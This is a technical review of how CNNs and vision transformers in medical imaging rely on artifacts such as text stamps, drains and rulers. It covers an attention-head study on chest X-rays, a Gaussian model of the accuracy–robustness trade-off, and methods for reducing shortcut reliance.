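They passed 200 chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection through ViT-B/16, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The network had learned from ImageNet photographs and had no training on X-rays at this stage. For each of the 144 heads they examined how the class token spread its attention over the 196 image tokens. One measure was entropy,

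$$H = -\sum_i a_i \log a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the share of attention that token $i$ receives. Equal attention to all tokens gives 5.28, and lower values mean greater concentration. The head they call L8H10 (layer 8, head 10) had the lowest entropy, 2.88, which corresponds to about 18 equally weighted tokens. It also attended to more distant parts of the image than the other two concentrated heads.

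On the first X-ray examined, attention head L8H10 gave 34.6% of its attention to a single token in the top left corner, where the letters "D CLINO" appeared. If attention were spread equally, each token would receive 0.5%. The highest value for any other head was 12.4%.

To check the other images, they divided the average attention in the top left 3×3 tokens by the average in the central 6×6 tokens, which represent the lungs. They called an image "spurious" if this ratio exceeded 2, and 123 of the 200 images (62%) met that threshold. The ratio averaged 57.5 in these images and 0.77 in the rest.

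The separation is less impressive than it looks, because images were grouped by this ratio. The two groups could not overlap, and a significance test between them was certain to succeed. The average ratio is high because the centre received very little attention. In the flagged images, the nine corner tokens received an average of 1.64% of attention each, or about 15% in total, which is roughly three times an equal share. Muhumuza and Kalenzi later describe the head as giving 34.6% of its attention to text in 62% of images, but the 34.6% comes from one X-ray.

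It is also uncertain whether the head responds to text itself. The flagged images had higher contrast in the corner and lower brightness, but edge density didn't differ significantly. Muhumuza and Kalenzi call L8H10 both an annotation reader and a corner-contrast detector, and their measurements fit the second description better.

#### Painting out the text

Next, they replaced the top left corner with a plain grey square. Attention to the centre rose almost eightfold, but attention to the corner also rose because the square stood out. They therefore switched to inpainting, which filled the corner with texture from the neighbouring area.

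After inpainting, attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images and attention to the centre rose in 140. Attention to the centre rose by an average factor of 1.52 in the flagged images and hardly changed in the others (a factor of 0.99). This supports the claim that something in the corner was drawing the head's attention. The centre had received so little attention before inpainting that it may still have received little after an increase of about 50%.

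The experiment measured attention and not diagnoses, so it says nothing about artifact reliance.

#### The replications

Muhumuza and Kalenzi repeated the search on 200 NIH X-rays and in two other transformers.

| Network | X-rays | Head | Images flagged | Mean ratio, flagged | Mean ratio, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | COVID-19 set | L8H10 | 62% | 57.5 | 0.77 |
| ViT-B/16 | NIH | L8H10 | 79% | 34.9 | 0.92 |
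| DeiT-B | COVID-19 set | L9H2 | 88% | 11.8 | 1.11 |
| ViT-L/16 | COVID-19 set | L8H8 | 80% | 16.2 | 0.53 |

The NIH result is the most persuasive because the researchers chose the head in advance and tested it on new images. In DeiT-B and ViT-L/16, they again searched all the heads for an unusual one, which made finding one more likely. The results still suggest that transformers commonly have a head that attends strongly to high-contrast corners. In ViT-B/16, this head was present before the network was trained on any diagnoses, so it can't have begun as a shortcut for disease.

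Fine-tuning on X-rays left the behaviour largely unchanged. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi trained only the last two layers, the share of flagged images went from 61.5% to 61.0%. Attention in layer 8 doesn't depend on later layers, so this training could not have affected the share, and even the change of one image is unexplained. Training all layers raised the share to 62.5%, and 121 of the 123 flagged images stayed flagged. The rise amounts to only two images, and the average ratio fell from 35.6 to 29.2, which is evidence against the researchers' suggestion that this training may entrench the shortcut. They also trained on only 200 images, which gave the head little chance to change.

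#### Removing the heads

Finally, they switched off L8H10 in a ViT that someone else had fine-tuned on CheXpert and counted how many of the 200 predicted diagnoses changed. They repeated this in a second classifier, trained to detect pneumonia. In the CheXpert classifier, they also switched off L8H10 together with the two other low-entropy heads, L7H2 and L9H3.

| Classifier | Heads removed | Predictions changed, flagged images | Predictions changed, other images | p-value |
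|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | L8H10 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| Pneumonia | L8H10 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.435 |
| CheXpert | all three | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

Removing these heads did not change more diagnoses in the flagged images than in the others, as it should have if the classifiers had been using the heads to read text. The changes look like the result of general damage to the network.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that the classifier continues to use the text after losing three heads because other heads carry the same information. They argue that the signal can't be weak, because inpainting had shown that the corner drives the head's attention.

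A simpler reading is that the classifiers don't use these heads for diagnosis. Inpainting showed that L8H10 responds to the corner, but not that this response affects the output. A network can encode a feature without using it, as in the skin classifiers that Rane and colleagues studied. The CheXpert classifier is also unlikely to have learned a link between these stamps and disease, since the stamps came from a different collection. It is doubtful that L7H2 and L9H3 encode the text at all, because neither put more than about 9% of its attention on any one token, and the researchers report no sign that either attends to the corner.

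The experiment is also too small to rule out a modest effect. It used 123 flagged and 77 other images, so the 95% interval for the difference after removing L8H10 extends roughly six percentage points either way.

Comparing diagnoses on the original and inpainted images could show which of the two interpretations is right. If several parts of the network encode the text and the classifier uses it, painting out the text should change the diagnoses, because this removes the information from all of them at once. If the classifier ignores the text, the diagnoses should stay about the same. Painting out an equally large area without text would serve as a control.

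That test would work equally well on a CNN, but the search for attention heads can't be run on one. All three networks in the study were transformers, so it offers no evidence that CNNs rely less on stamped text. Older work suggests that CNNs can rely on it too. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes CNNs trained on limb X-rays whose heat maps highlighted the labels on the images. When the researchers covered the labels and trained again, the maps highlighted the bones.

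## Do more accurate backbones rely less on artifacts?

If two classifiers detect the signs of disease equally well, the one that also uses an artifact will be more accurate on ordinary test images. But backbones differ in how well they detect those signs, so the more accurate of two backbones may rely on artifacts more, less or to the same extent. A simple model with one disease cue and one artifact cue shows how each can happen.

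### Why a trade-off can exist

Let $y$ be 1 for an image with the disease and −1 for an image without it, and suppose both are equally common. The backbone extracts two numbers from each image, a disease cue $d$ and an artifact cue $a$. For a given diagnosis they are independent and follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with variance 1:

$$d \mid y \sim \mathcal N(\mu y,\,1), \qquad a \mid y \sim \mathcal N(m y,\,1)$$

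The strengths $\mu$ and $m$ measure how clearly each cue separates the diagnoses. Dividing the probability of the two numbers under one diagnosis by their probability under the other gives the log-odds of disease:

$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid d,a)}{P(y=-1\mid d,a)} = 2\mu d + 2ma$$

The most accurate classifier therefore predicts disease when $s = \mu d + ma$ is positive. Among diseased images, $s$ has a mean of $\mu^2+m^2$ and a variance of $\mu^2+m^2$, and healthy images are the mirror image. If $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$, clean accuracy is

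$$\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu^2+m^2}{\sqrt{\mu^2+m^2}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\mu^2+m^2}\right)$$

Now apply the same classifier to images in which the artifact's mean is $m'y$ instead of $my$. The mean of $s$ becomes $\mu^2+mm'$ and its variance stays the same, so

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{shifted}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu^2+mm'}{\sqrt{\mu^2+m^2}}\right)$$

With $\mu = m = 1$, the best classifier is 92.1% accurate, while one that uses only the disease cue reaches $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%. The best classifier's accuracy falls to 76.0% if the artifact becomes uninformative ($m'=0$) and to 50% if the artifact's link to the disease reverses ($m'=-1$). The classifier that uses only the disease cue stays at 84.1% in both cases. The table keeps $\mu$ at 1 and varies the artifact's strength.

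| Artifact strength $m$ | Clean accuracy | Artifact uninformative | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 86.8% | 81.4% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| 1.5 | 96.4% | 71.0% | 24.4% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 67.3% | 9.0% |

A weak artifact ($m = 0.5$) adds 2.7 points of clean accuracy but subtracts 9.3 points if its link to the disease reverses. Once the artifact is stronger than the disease cue, a reversal pushes accuracy below chance. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports below-chance accuracy for standard training when the researchers flipped an extreme spurious correlation in the test data. Another model in that study did exceptionally well on the flipped data, but only because it relied completely on the correlation that held there.

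Complete reversals are probably rare in hospitals. A chest drain can become almost uninformative, as in an emergency department, but it never becomes a sign of healthy lungs. The middle column of results is therefore closer to what usually happens.

### Why backbones can escape it

The table holds $\mu$ fixed, but a better backbone may extract a clearer disease cue from the same images. Here are three hypothetical backbones, each with the best possible classification layer for its own two cues.

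| Backbone | $\mu$ | $m$ | Clean accuracy | Artifact uninformative | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 92.1% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| B | 1.5 | 1 | 96.4% | 89.4% | 75.6% |
| C | 1 | 1.5 | 96.4% | 71.0% | 24.4% |

B beats A in every column, so comparing only these two would show no trade-off, but comparing A with C would show a severe one. B and C have identical clean accuracy because it depends only on $\mu^2+m^2$, which is the same whichever cue is stronger.

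B does better than A even though both give the artifact the same weight. The artifact cue's coefficient in the log-odds is $2m$, which is 2 for both backbones, so changing $a$ from −1 to 1 raises the log-odds of disease by 4 in each. B loses less accuracy because its stronger disease evidence more often outweighs the artifact. For the same reason, B would have a lower flip rate than A, so B relies less on the artifact if reliance is measured by flip rate, but not if it is measured by the change in log-odds.

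Better features alone don't guarantee that a classifier will ignore artifacts, even when those features are enough to diagnose perfectly from the lesion. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied easy tasks in which a classifier could succeed without the spurious cue, and found that standard training can still lead it to use one. They trace this to a geometric and a statistical imbalance that spurious correlations create in the training data.

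### Three comparisons with different answers

Researchers can look for a trade-off between accuracy and robustness to artifacts by comparing different architectures, different training settings for one architecture, or a model before and after a correction for artifacts. Results from one of these comparisons provide little evidence about the others.

Both $\mu$ and $m$ can change between architectures, so a more accurate backbone can rely either more or less on artifacts. In Ghosal and Li's main comparison on bird photographs, the network with the highest average accuracy also had the highest worst-group accuracy. Reviewers report the opposite pattern in Murphy and colleagues' work on X-rays, where the CNNs were slightly more accurate but the transformer was less affected by hidden subgroups.

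Within one architecture, the cues stay roughly the same and settings such as the length of training mostly change how much weight each receives. Suppose the score is $d + wa$. Then

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu+wm}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}\right), \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{shifted}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu+wm'}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}\right)$$

For backbone A, clean accuracy is highest at $w=1$. Halving the weight to 0.5 lowers clean accuracy only from 92.1% to 91.0%, but raises accuracy after a reversal from 50.0% to 67.3%. Doubling the weight to 2 also gives a clean accuracy of 91.0%, but lowers accuracy after a reversal to 32.7%. Two training runs of one network can therefore have the same clean accuracy but differ by more than 30 points on images that conflict with the artifact.

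A correction deliberately reduces $w$. Removing all of backbone A's reliance would lower its clean accuracy and raise its accuracy after a reversal, both to 84.1%. A drop in clean accuracy is most likely in this comparison, because the network stops using a cue that helps on the original data. Such a drop doesn't imply that a more accurate backbone must rely more on artifacts.

### When accuracy rises on familiar and shifted images together

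Most of the strongest evidence that accurate models are also robust comes from outside medicine. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on data from the same source as the training data and on shifted data. They converted the accuracies with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. On most datasets, the two converted accuracies lay close to a rising straight line when plotted against each other.

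A line relating accuracy on the original test images to accuracy on shifted images explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected version of ImageNet, and 98.4% among 162 satellite image classifiers tested on images from later years. CNNs, vision transformers and much older methods such as nearest neighbours could all lie on the same line. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training images only moved it along the line. On such data, the more accurate backbone is also the better choice for shifted images.

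The medical dataset, Camelyon17, was an exception. It contains small images of tissue from breast cancer patients, and the task is to detect tumour. The test images come from a hospital absent from the training data and differ mainly in staining and imaging. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. ImageNet pre-training didn't strengthen the correlation between the two accuracies. Strong augmentation reduced the variation considerably but didn't remove it.

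Miller and colleagues explain the straight lines with a Gaussian model that has many features instead of two. In their model, the shift multiplies the separation between the classes by $\alpha$, multiplies the noise by $\gamma$, and moves the class means in a random direction. For a linear classifier trained without knowledge of that direction,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}})$$

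and the error in this approximation shrinks as the number of features grows. With $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$, the value in their simulation, any classifier with 92.1% clean accuracy would have about 83.9% on the shifted data, and any with 96.4% would have about 89.6%.

In the two-cue calculation, backbones B and C end up 51 points apart when the link reverses, although by this rule they would do equally well on shifted data. The rule fails there because the shift isn't random. A random direction among thousands of features is almost unrelated to the few that the classifier uses, but when an artifact loses its link with the disease, the change affects a feature the classifier learned to use. Miller and colleagues warn that the relationship can become highly non-linear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift.

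### When they move in opposite directions

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. ("ID" means in-distribution, or familiar, and "OOD" means out-of-distribution, or shifted.) They froze ten DenseNet-121 backbones that differed in their random seed, then retrained the final layer of each for one to ten passes through the data, with ten seeds, to produce 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every backbone, accuracy at the new hospital tended to fall as accuracy at the familiar ones rose.

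Accuracy at the familiar hospitals varied little, so the team also trained sets of 24 final layers together, with a penalty that pushed them to use different features. The resulting classifiers covered a wider range. As their accuracy at the familiar hospitals increased, their accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell.

Earlier studies could miss this pattern because of how they chose their models. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten backbones together, the downward trends disappeared. The points formed a vertical line because the classifiers had similar accuracy on familiar data but widely varying accuracy at the new hospital. A study that keeps only the models with the highest accuracy on familiar data can also miss the pattern, since it discards models that are somewhat less accurate on that data but more robust.

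They also found inverse patterns of varying strength on four of five further datasets, this time with ordinary training methods. On Waterbirds, one of the four, familiar accuracy and shifted accuracy peaked at different points in training. In their theoretical argument, adding a spurious feature to a linear model lowers the error on familiar data and raises it on shifted data, provided that the feature's link with the label changes enough. This is like raising $w$ in the formulas above.

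The Camelyon17 result is about training settings within one CNN design, and much of it concerns only the final layer, so it doesn't show that a more accurate architecture will be less robust. The trade-off also isn't a fixed limit on that dataset, because methods that build in knowledge of the task have exceeded the best accuracy in the experiments on both familiar and shifted data.

### Why the test data matter

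Later work has focused on what the shifted test sets contain. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that out-of-distribution accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy on many popular benchmarks because those benchmarks include no harmful change in the spurious correlations. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* supports this, reporting no strong positive correlation between the two accuracies on benchmarks where the spurious correlations reverse.

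The relationship can also be curved. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes a moon-shaped pattern between the accuracies on different subpopulations when a spurious correlation is present. A spurious correlation also affects a method that uses how often pairs of models agree to estimate accuracy at a new site without labels. Agreement and accuracy followed almost the same line when there was no spurious correlation, but agreement lay above accuracy when there was one, as we would expect if models that share a shortcut make the same mistakes. A hospital that used agreement to check its classifiers could therefore overestimate their accuracy.

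*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative, and that shortcuts can create the same conditions. Medical datasets often have wrong labels, irrelevant features and shortcuts.

Even when models with higher accuracy on familiar data also have higher average accuracy at a new hospital, that average can hide failures caused by spurious correlations. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches shifted data for groups of images on which the models that are more accurate on familiar data are no longer more accurate. In chest X-rays, according to MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly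 aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, despite high average accuracy there.

Because OODSelect searches for failures, some of what it finds could be due to chance. The team reports that the images in each group have something recognisable in common, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The finding is still about differences between models in general and doesn't show how any of them responds to a drain.

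### Clean accuracy on skin images

Recent comparisons on skin images often favour transformers. In *CNNs, Transformers, Hybrid, and Vision Language Models for Skin Cancer Detection*, Dey, Yan and Hajjdiab (2026) fine-tuned twelve networks to separate three kinds of skin cancer from three non-cancerous conditions. They used PAD-UFES-20, a set of 2,298 smartphone images from 1,373 patients in Brazilian primary care, and kept each patient's images in the same split.

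| Family | Networks, from lowest to highest AUC | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | InceptionV3, EfficientNet-B3, ResNet50, DenseNet121 | 0.877–0.903 |
| Transformer | ViT-S/16, Swin-T, CrossViT-S, DeiT-S | 0.914–0.922 |
| Mixed convolution and attention | CoAtNet-0, MaxViT-T | 0.927–0.928 |
| Pre-trained on images and text | CLIP ViT-B/16, SigLIP | 0.915–0.930 |

Every transformer had a higher AUC than every CNN, but the best CNN was only 0.019 below the best plain transformer. The reported results are consistent with a test set containing 176 cancers, which would give each AUC a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±0.03. The comparison also used a single random seed, gave the transformers stronger augmentation than the CNNs, and included no recent CNN such as ConvNeXt. The two mixed CNN-transformer networks beat all the plain transformers, so AUC did not consistently rise as networks used less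 convolution.

Dey and colleagues applied no cropping and no artifact removal, so anything beside the lesion was available to all twelve networks. The Gaussian model shows how little an artifact would have to contribute to produce the gap. Its AUC is

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2(\mu^2+m^2)}\right)$$

which means that $\mu^2+m^2$ is about 0.84 for the best CNN and 1.00 for the best plain transformer. The difference of 0.16 could come entirely from better reading of the lesion. It could also come from an artifact that the transformer uses and the CNN ignores, even if that artifact had an AUC of only about 0.72 by itself.

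### Moving to a new clinic

Testing at another clinic may help show whether a model relies on artifacts, since an artifact's link with the diagnosis may not hold there. Two studies trained CNNs and transformers on ISIC images and then tested them on images from elsewhere. *Clinical Application of Vision Transformers for Melanoma Classification* (Garcia, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 187 images from a US veterans' dermatology clinic, 91 of them melanomas. *Cascade Classification of Dermoscopic Images of Skin Neoplasms with Controllable Sensitivity* (Kozachok, Seregin and colleagues, 2026) used two Russian collections. The table shows results for the harder one, from Sechenov University, which has 57 malignant and 20 benign lesions. The figures for the US clinic are averages of five runs without synthetic training images.

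| Network | Family | New clinic | AUC, ISIC | AUC, new clinic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | US | 0.920 | 0.900 | −0.020 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | US | 0.916 | 0.884 | −0.032 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | CNN | US | 0.927 | 0.882 | −0.045 |
| ResNet-152 | CNN | US | 0.908 | 0.862 | −0.046 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | CNN | US | 0.888 | 0.839 | −0.049 |
| DenseNet-201 | CNN | US | 0.915 | 0.852 | −0.063 |
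| EfficientNetV2-S | CNN | Sechenov | 0.960 | 0.893 | −0.067 |
| Swin-S | transformer | Sechenov | 0.966 | 0.891 | −0.075 |
| ConvNeXt-S | CNN | Sechenov | 0.965 | 0.858 | −0.107 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | Sechenov | 0.952 | 0.797 | −0.155 |

ViT-B/16 lost less performance than any CNN in the American test but more than any other network at Sechenov. The difference in clinics or in training could have changed the ranking. Garcia and colleagues froze the pre-trained backbones and trained only the classification layers, while Kozachok and colleagues fine-tuned every layer, using the same learning rate for all four networks.

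The samples are also too small for most of these rankings to be reliable. At Sechenov, ViT-B/16 had a significantly lower AUC than Swin-S (p = 0.006) and EfficientNetV2-S (p = 0.035), but after correction for six comparisons only the difference from Swin-S, which is also a transformer, remained significant. In the American data, Garcia and colleagues tested each network only against a commercial product. ViT-L/16's lead of about 0.045 over that product wasn't significant (p = 0.070), so its smaller lead of 0.018 over ConvNeXt-XL is weak evidence. Adding synthetic training images improved ViT-L/16's performance further, but that model had also been used to select the images, which may have favoured it.

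Even a reliable ranking of the accuracy drops would not show which backbones rely more on artifacts. In the Gaussian model, a network that ignores the artifact completely still falls from 93.3% to 84.1% accuracy if harder-to-diagnose lesions or a worse camera at the new clinic weaken the disease cue from $\mu = 1.5$ to 1. Backbone A, which relies heavily on the artifact, loses no accuracy at a clinic where the artifact keeps its link with the disease. When the link disappears, backbone B loses less than A, although both give the artifact the same weight.

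The Sechenov results mix several such causes. About three quarters of the Sechenov lesions were malignant, compared with about a fifth in training, because the patients had been referred for suspected cancer. The networks detected only 53 to 67% of the cancers at the usual threshold of 0.5, and their probabilities of malignancy were too low. Correcting for the different share of cancers roughly halved the mismatch between predicted and actual risk. That difference can't explain the fall in AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold or on how common the disease is, but harder cases or different equipment could. Kozachok and colleagues also split the ISIC data by image rather than by patient, so photographs of one lesion may have ended up in both training and test sets. That would inflate the AUC on the ISIC test set and exaggerate the drop.

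Performance barely dropped on their other Russian collection, which came from a mobile dermoscopy system. ViT-B/16 scored 0.956 there, against 0.952 on ISIC. The collection had only 22 malignant lesions among 472 images, too few to separate the architectures. It was also a poor test for shortcuts because the team had excluded low-quality images, including those with foreign objects in the frame. This was reasonable for checking diagnostic performance, but it may have removed the images on which a network that relies on rulers or patches would fail.

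The best network in the American test may have relied on features outside the lesion. Garcia and colleagues plotted the attention of a ViT-L/16 that had been further fine-tuned and reached an AUC of 0.926 at the clinic. In several benign moles, its attention fell more on hairs around the lesion than on the pigmented centre. They consider this consistent with clinical experience, because hair growing within a lesion often indicates a benign mole, but hair elsewhere on the skin has no such meaning. Removing only the hair outside the lesions from the images would show whether ViT-L/16 relies on it more than ConvNeXt-XL does, which we can't tell from their AUCs or performance drops.

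## Do methods that reduce reliance work on both kinds of backbone, and at what cost?

Methods for reducing reliance on artifacts change the training images, the loss, the final classification layer or the features inside the backbone. On bird photographs, editing the final layer helped both a CNN and a ViT and almost removed the gap between them. On medical images, researchers have mostly tried each method on only one kind of backbone, so it isn't known whether the same would happen there.

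### Changing the images

The simplest approach is to remove the artifact before training, but this can also erase signs of disease, which may be why hair removal lowered melanoma scores in SkinGenBench. Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*, keep the lesion and repaint everything around it. They used EfficientNet-B4, a CNN, to separate melanoma from other lesions in HAM10000. Their method has four steps:

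1. Use a classifier trained on the original images to make two heat maps for each image. Add very faint noise and check whether the classifier's heat map stays the same.
2. Ignore the upper right corner, where rulers often appear, and combine the two maps into an outline of the lesion.
3. Keep the pixels inside the outline and replace the rest with textured synthetic skin in one of six tones. If the heat map was unstable, make two such copies with more varied tones instead of one.
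4. Train a new network on the original and repainted images, with repainted copies of both melanomas and other lesions.

They also put synthetic skin around the 342 test lesions to measure reliance on the background. The accuracies in the table are averages over five runs. The last row comes from one trained network of each kind, tested on 150 lesions with six backgrounds each.

| Measure | Standard training | CAMEO |
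|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original images | 82.7% | 83.6% |
| Accuracy, synthetic backgrounds | 74.5% | 81.5% |
| Diagnoses that changed with the background | 19.8% | 5.4% |

The correction did not clearly reduce performance on ordinary images. Without worst-group accuracies, we can't tell how it affected groups such as benign lesions with a ruler.

The test backgrounds resemble the ones CAMEO trained on, which could exaggerate its benefit. However, a network trained with random backgrounds that didn't imitate skin tones did just as well on the same test (81.6%, against 81.0% for the main CAMEO network). The gain therefore seems to come from varying the background, with realistic skin tones adding little. Texture does matter, since an earlier version that filled the background with one flat colour was 78.7% accurate on the original images but only 56.4% accurate on the synthetic backgrounds.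 The network probably learned to use the flat colour as a new shortcut.

There is little evidence so far of a benefit on real images from other sources. On 100 ISIC images of darker skin, CAMEO got 66 right and the network with standard training got 64.

Researchers could train any backbone on the repainted images. The outlines came from a CNN's heat maps, but researchers could save them and train a ViT on the same images. This would allow a fair comparison of how much each backbone gains, without making heat maps from the ViT.

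### Changing the loss

Group reweighting changes how much each training image counts. GroupDRO, a widely used version, minimises the average loss in whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ is its loss on one image. GroupDRO needs an artifact label for every training image. Just Train Twice (JTT) avoids this by training one network normally, then training a second with more weight on the images the first misclassified.

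*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) lists worst-group accuracies for ResNet-50 on the Waterbirds photographs: 75.3% after standard training, 86.7% with JTT and 91.4% with GroupDRO.

Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *SpurCon*, combine reweighting with a contrastive loss, which brings the feature vectors of some images closer together and pushes others apart. Their method also has four steps:

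1. Pass each image through a frozen backbone pre-trained on images and text. For medical images they used BiomedCLIP, whose standard image encoder is a ViT.
2. Have an expert label the artifact in ten images from each group. Average the feature vectors of the images with the artifact, do the same for those without it, and assign every other training image to the closer average.
3. Train a small network on top of the frozen features, using the contrastive loss.
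4. Train a logistic regression classifier on the result. On the medical datasets, this last step gives more weight to images from rare groups.

The loss for image $i$, with feature vector $z_i$, is

$$\mathcal L_i = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{\alpha_k}{|P_k|}\sum_{p \in P_k}\log\frac{\exp(\langle z_i, z_p\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{a \ne i}\exp(\langle z_i, z_a\rangle/\tau)}$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a scaling constant. All the images in $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$ have the same diagnosis as image $i$. Those in $P_1$ come from the same patient but differ in artifact status, and have weight $\alpha_1 = 4$. Those in $P_2$ share both the patient and the artifact status ($\alpha_2 = 2$), and those in $P_3$ come from other patients ($\alpha_3 = 1$).

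Suppose image $i$ shows an undrained pneumothorax. Its similarity is 0.2 to the same patient's X-ray with a drain, 0.8 to another patient's pneumothorax and 0.6 to a healthy X-ray. With $\tau = 0.5$, the first pair contributes 7.5 to the loss and the second only 0.7. Training therefore pulls most strongly on the first pair, the same patient's X-rays with and without a drain.

The next table compares SpurCon with logistic regression on the same frozen features, with and without group reweighting. The cue is the background in Waterbirds, any medical device in CheXpert and a ruler in ISIC 2020. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent.

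| Dataset | No correction | Reweighting only | SpurCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 89.0 / 58.1 | 88.6 / 79.4 | 94.5 / 87.1 |
| CheXpert, pneumothorax | 63.9 / 35.6 | 80.0 / 71.0 | 80.7 / 73.0 |
| ISIC 2020, malignancy | 98.2 / 0.0 | 74.8 / 58.6 | 80.3 / 65.0 |

On CheXpert, reweighting produced nearly all of the gain, and the contrastive loss added only two points.

The zero on ISIC 2020 probably reflects a poorly placed decision threshold rather than a severe ruler shortcut. Only 115 of the 6,345 test lesions are malignant, so a classifier that called every lesion benign would be 98.2% accurate, the same as the uncorrected classifier. AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was slightly higher for the uncorrected classifier (0.863) than for SpurCon (0.848). Rulers were also only a weak cue, since 3.4% of the training and validation lesions with a ruler were malignant, compared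 with 1.5% of those without one. The 18-point drop in average accuracy with SpurCon is thus mostly due to more false alarms when cancers are rare, not to the loss of a shortcut.

The reweighted classifier shows signs of a ruler effect. Its worst-group accuracy of 58.6% matches 366 correct out of the 625 benign lesions with a ruler, and no whole number of images in either malignant group gives that percentage. The average accuracy then implies that it correctly classified about 77% of benign lesions without a ruler. A ruler shortcut would produce this difference, but lesions that doctors chose to measure may also look more suspicious.

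Nadir and colleagues report that SpurCon beat JTT on ISIC 2020, where JTT had a worst-group accuracy of 51.0% and an average accuracy of 91.4%. However, they ran JTT on a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet. Simple reweighting of the BiomedCLIP features also had a higher worst-group accuracy than JTT on both medical datasets, so SpurCon's advantage may come from the features rather than its contrastive loss.

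SpurCon also depends on its estimated artifact labels, which were good for devices in CheXpert (AUC 0.973) but weaker for rulers (0.809). Deliberately corrupting another 20% of the ruler labels lowered worst-group accuracy to 54.7%, below the result for reweighting alone.

### Changing the final layer

Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments showed that a network trained with a shortcut can keep most of the real features even when its final layer does not use them. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) takes advantage of this by freezing the backbone and retraining only the final layer, on images in which the groups are balanced.

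Results for DFR vary between studies. With ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, Hakemi and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 92.9%, while Nadir and colleagues, who used estimated background labels, got 82.2%. That 10.7-point difference is about as large as the gap between Swin-Base and ConvNeXt-B in Ghosal and Li's comparison, so the details of a correction can matter as much as the choice of backbone.

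Hakemi and colleagues go further and change just one weight for each class, without retraining the classifier:

1. Copy the trained classifier and replace its final layer with one that predicts the cue, such as land or water. Train only this new layer.
2. Score each connection in the new layer by how active it is for the cue and how much the loss depends on it. The score also favours connections that are active for few classes.
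3. Find the matching weight $w_j$ in the original classifier and change it.

If $w$ is the full list of weights for a class, the replacement is

$$w_j' = -\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2 - w_j^2 + 1}{w_j}$$

This makes the new decision boundary perpendicular to the old one. The full change is usually too drastic, so the method blends the new and old values, $r\,w_j' + (1-r)\,w_j$. For a hypothetical class with weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, the first weight would become −1.88 under the full change. With $r = 0.13$, which appears to be the best setting found for Waterbirds, the blended weight is 0.28, so the feature still counts towards the class, but about half as much as before.

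They tested this on ResNet-50 and on ViT-B/16 networks from Ghosal and Li's study. The table shows accuracy in percent. Each ResNet-50 average is the sum of the reported worst-group accuracy and gap.

| Network and data | Average before | Average after | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 99.7 | 95.1 | 75.3 | 93.2 |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 96.8 | 96.2 | 89.3 | 93.6 |
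| ResNet-50, CelebA | 95.9 | 90.3 | 48.8 | 84.9 |
| ViT-B/16, CelebA | 97.4 | 97.1 | 94.1 | 95.4 |

Editing the weight helped both backbones and lowered the ViT's average accuracy less than ResNet-50's. The size of ResNet-50's drop on Waterbirds is uncertain, because its average of 99.7% after standard training is far above the 92 to 95% that Ghosal and Li found for their convolutional networks. The CelebA results can't be used to compare the backbones, because ResNet-50 was trained to recognise blond hair, while Ghosal and Li had trained their ViTs to recognise gray hair.

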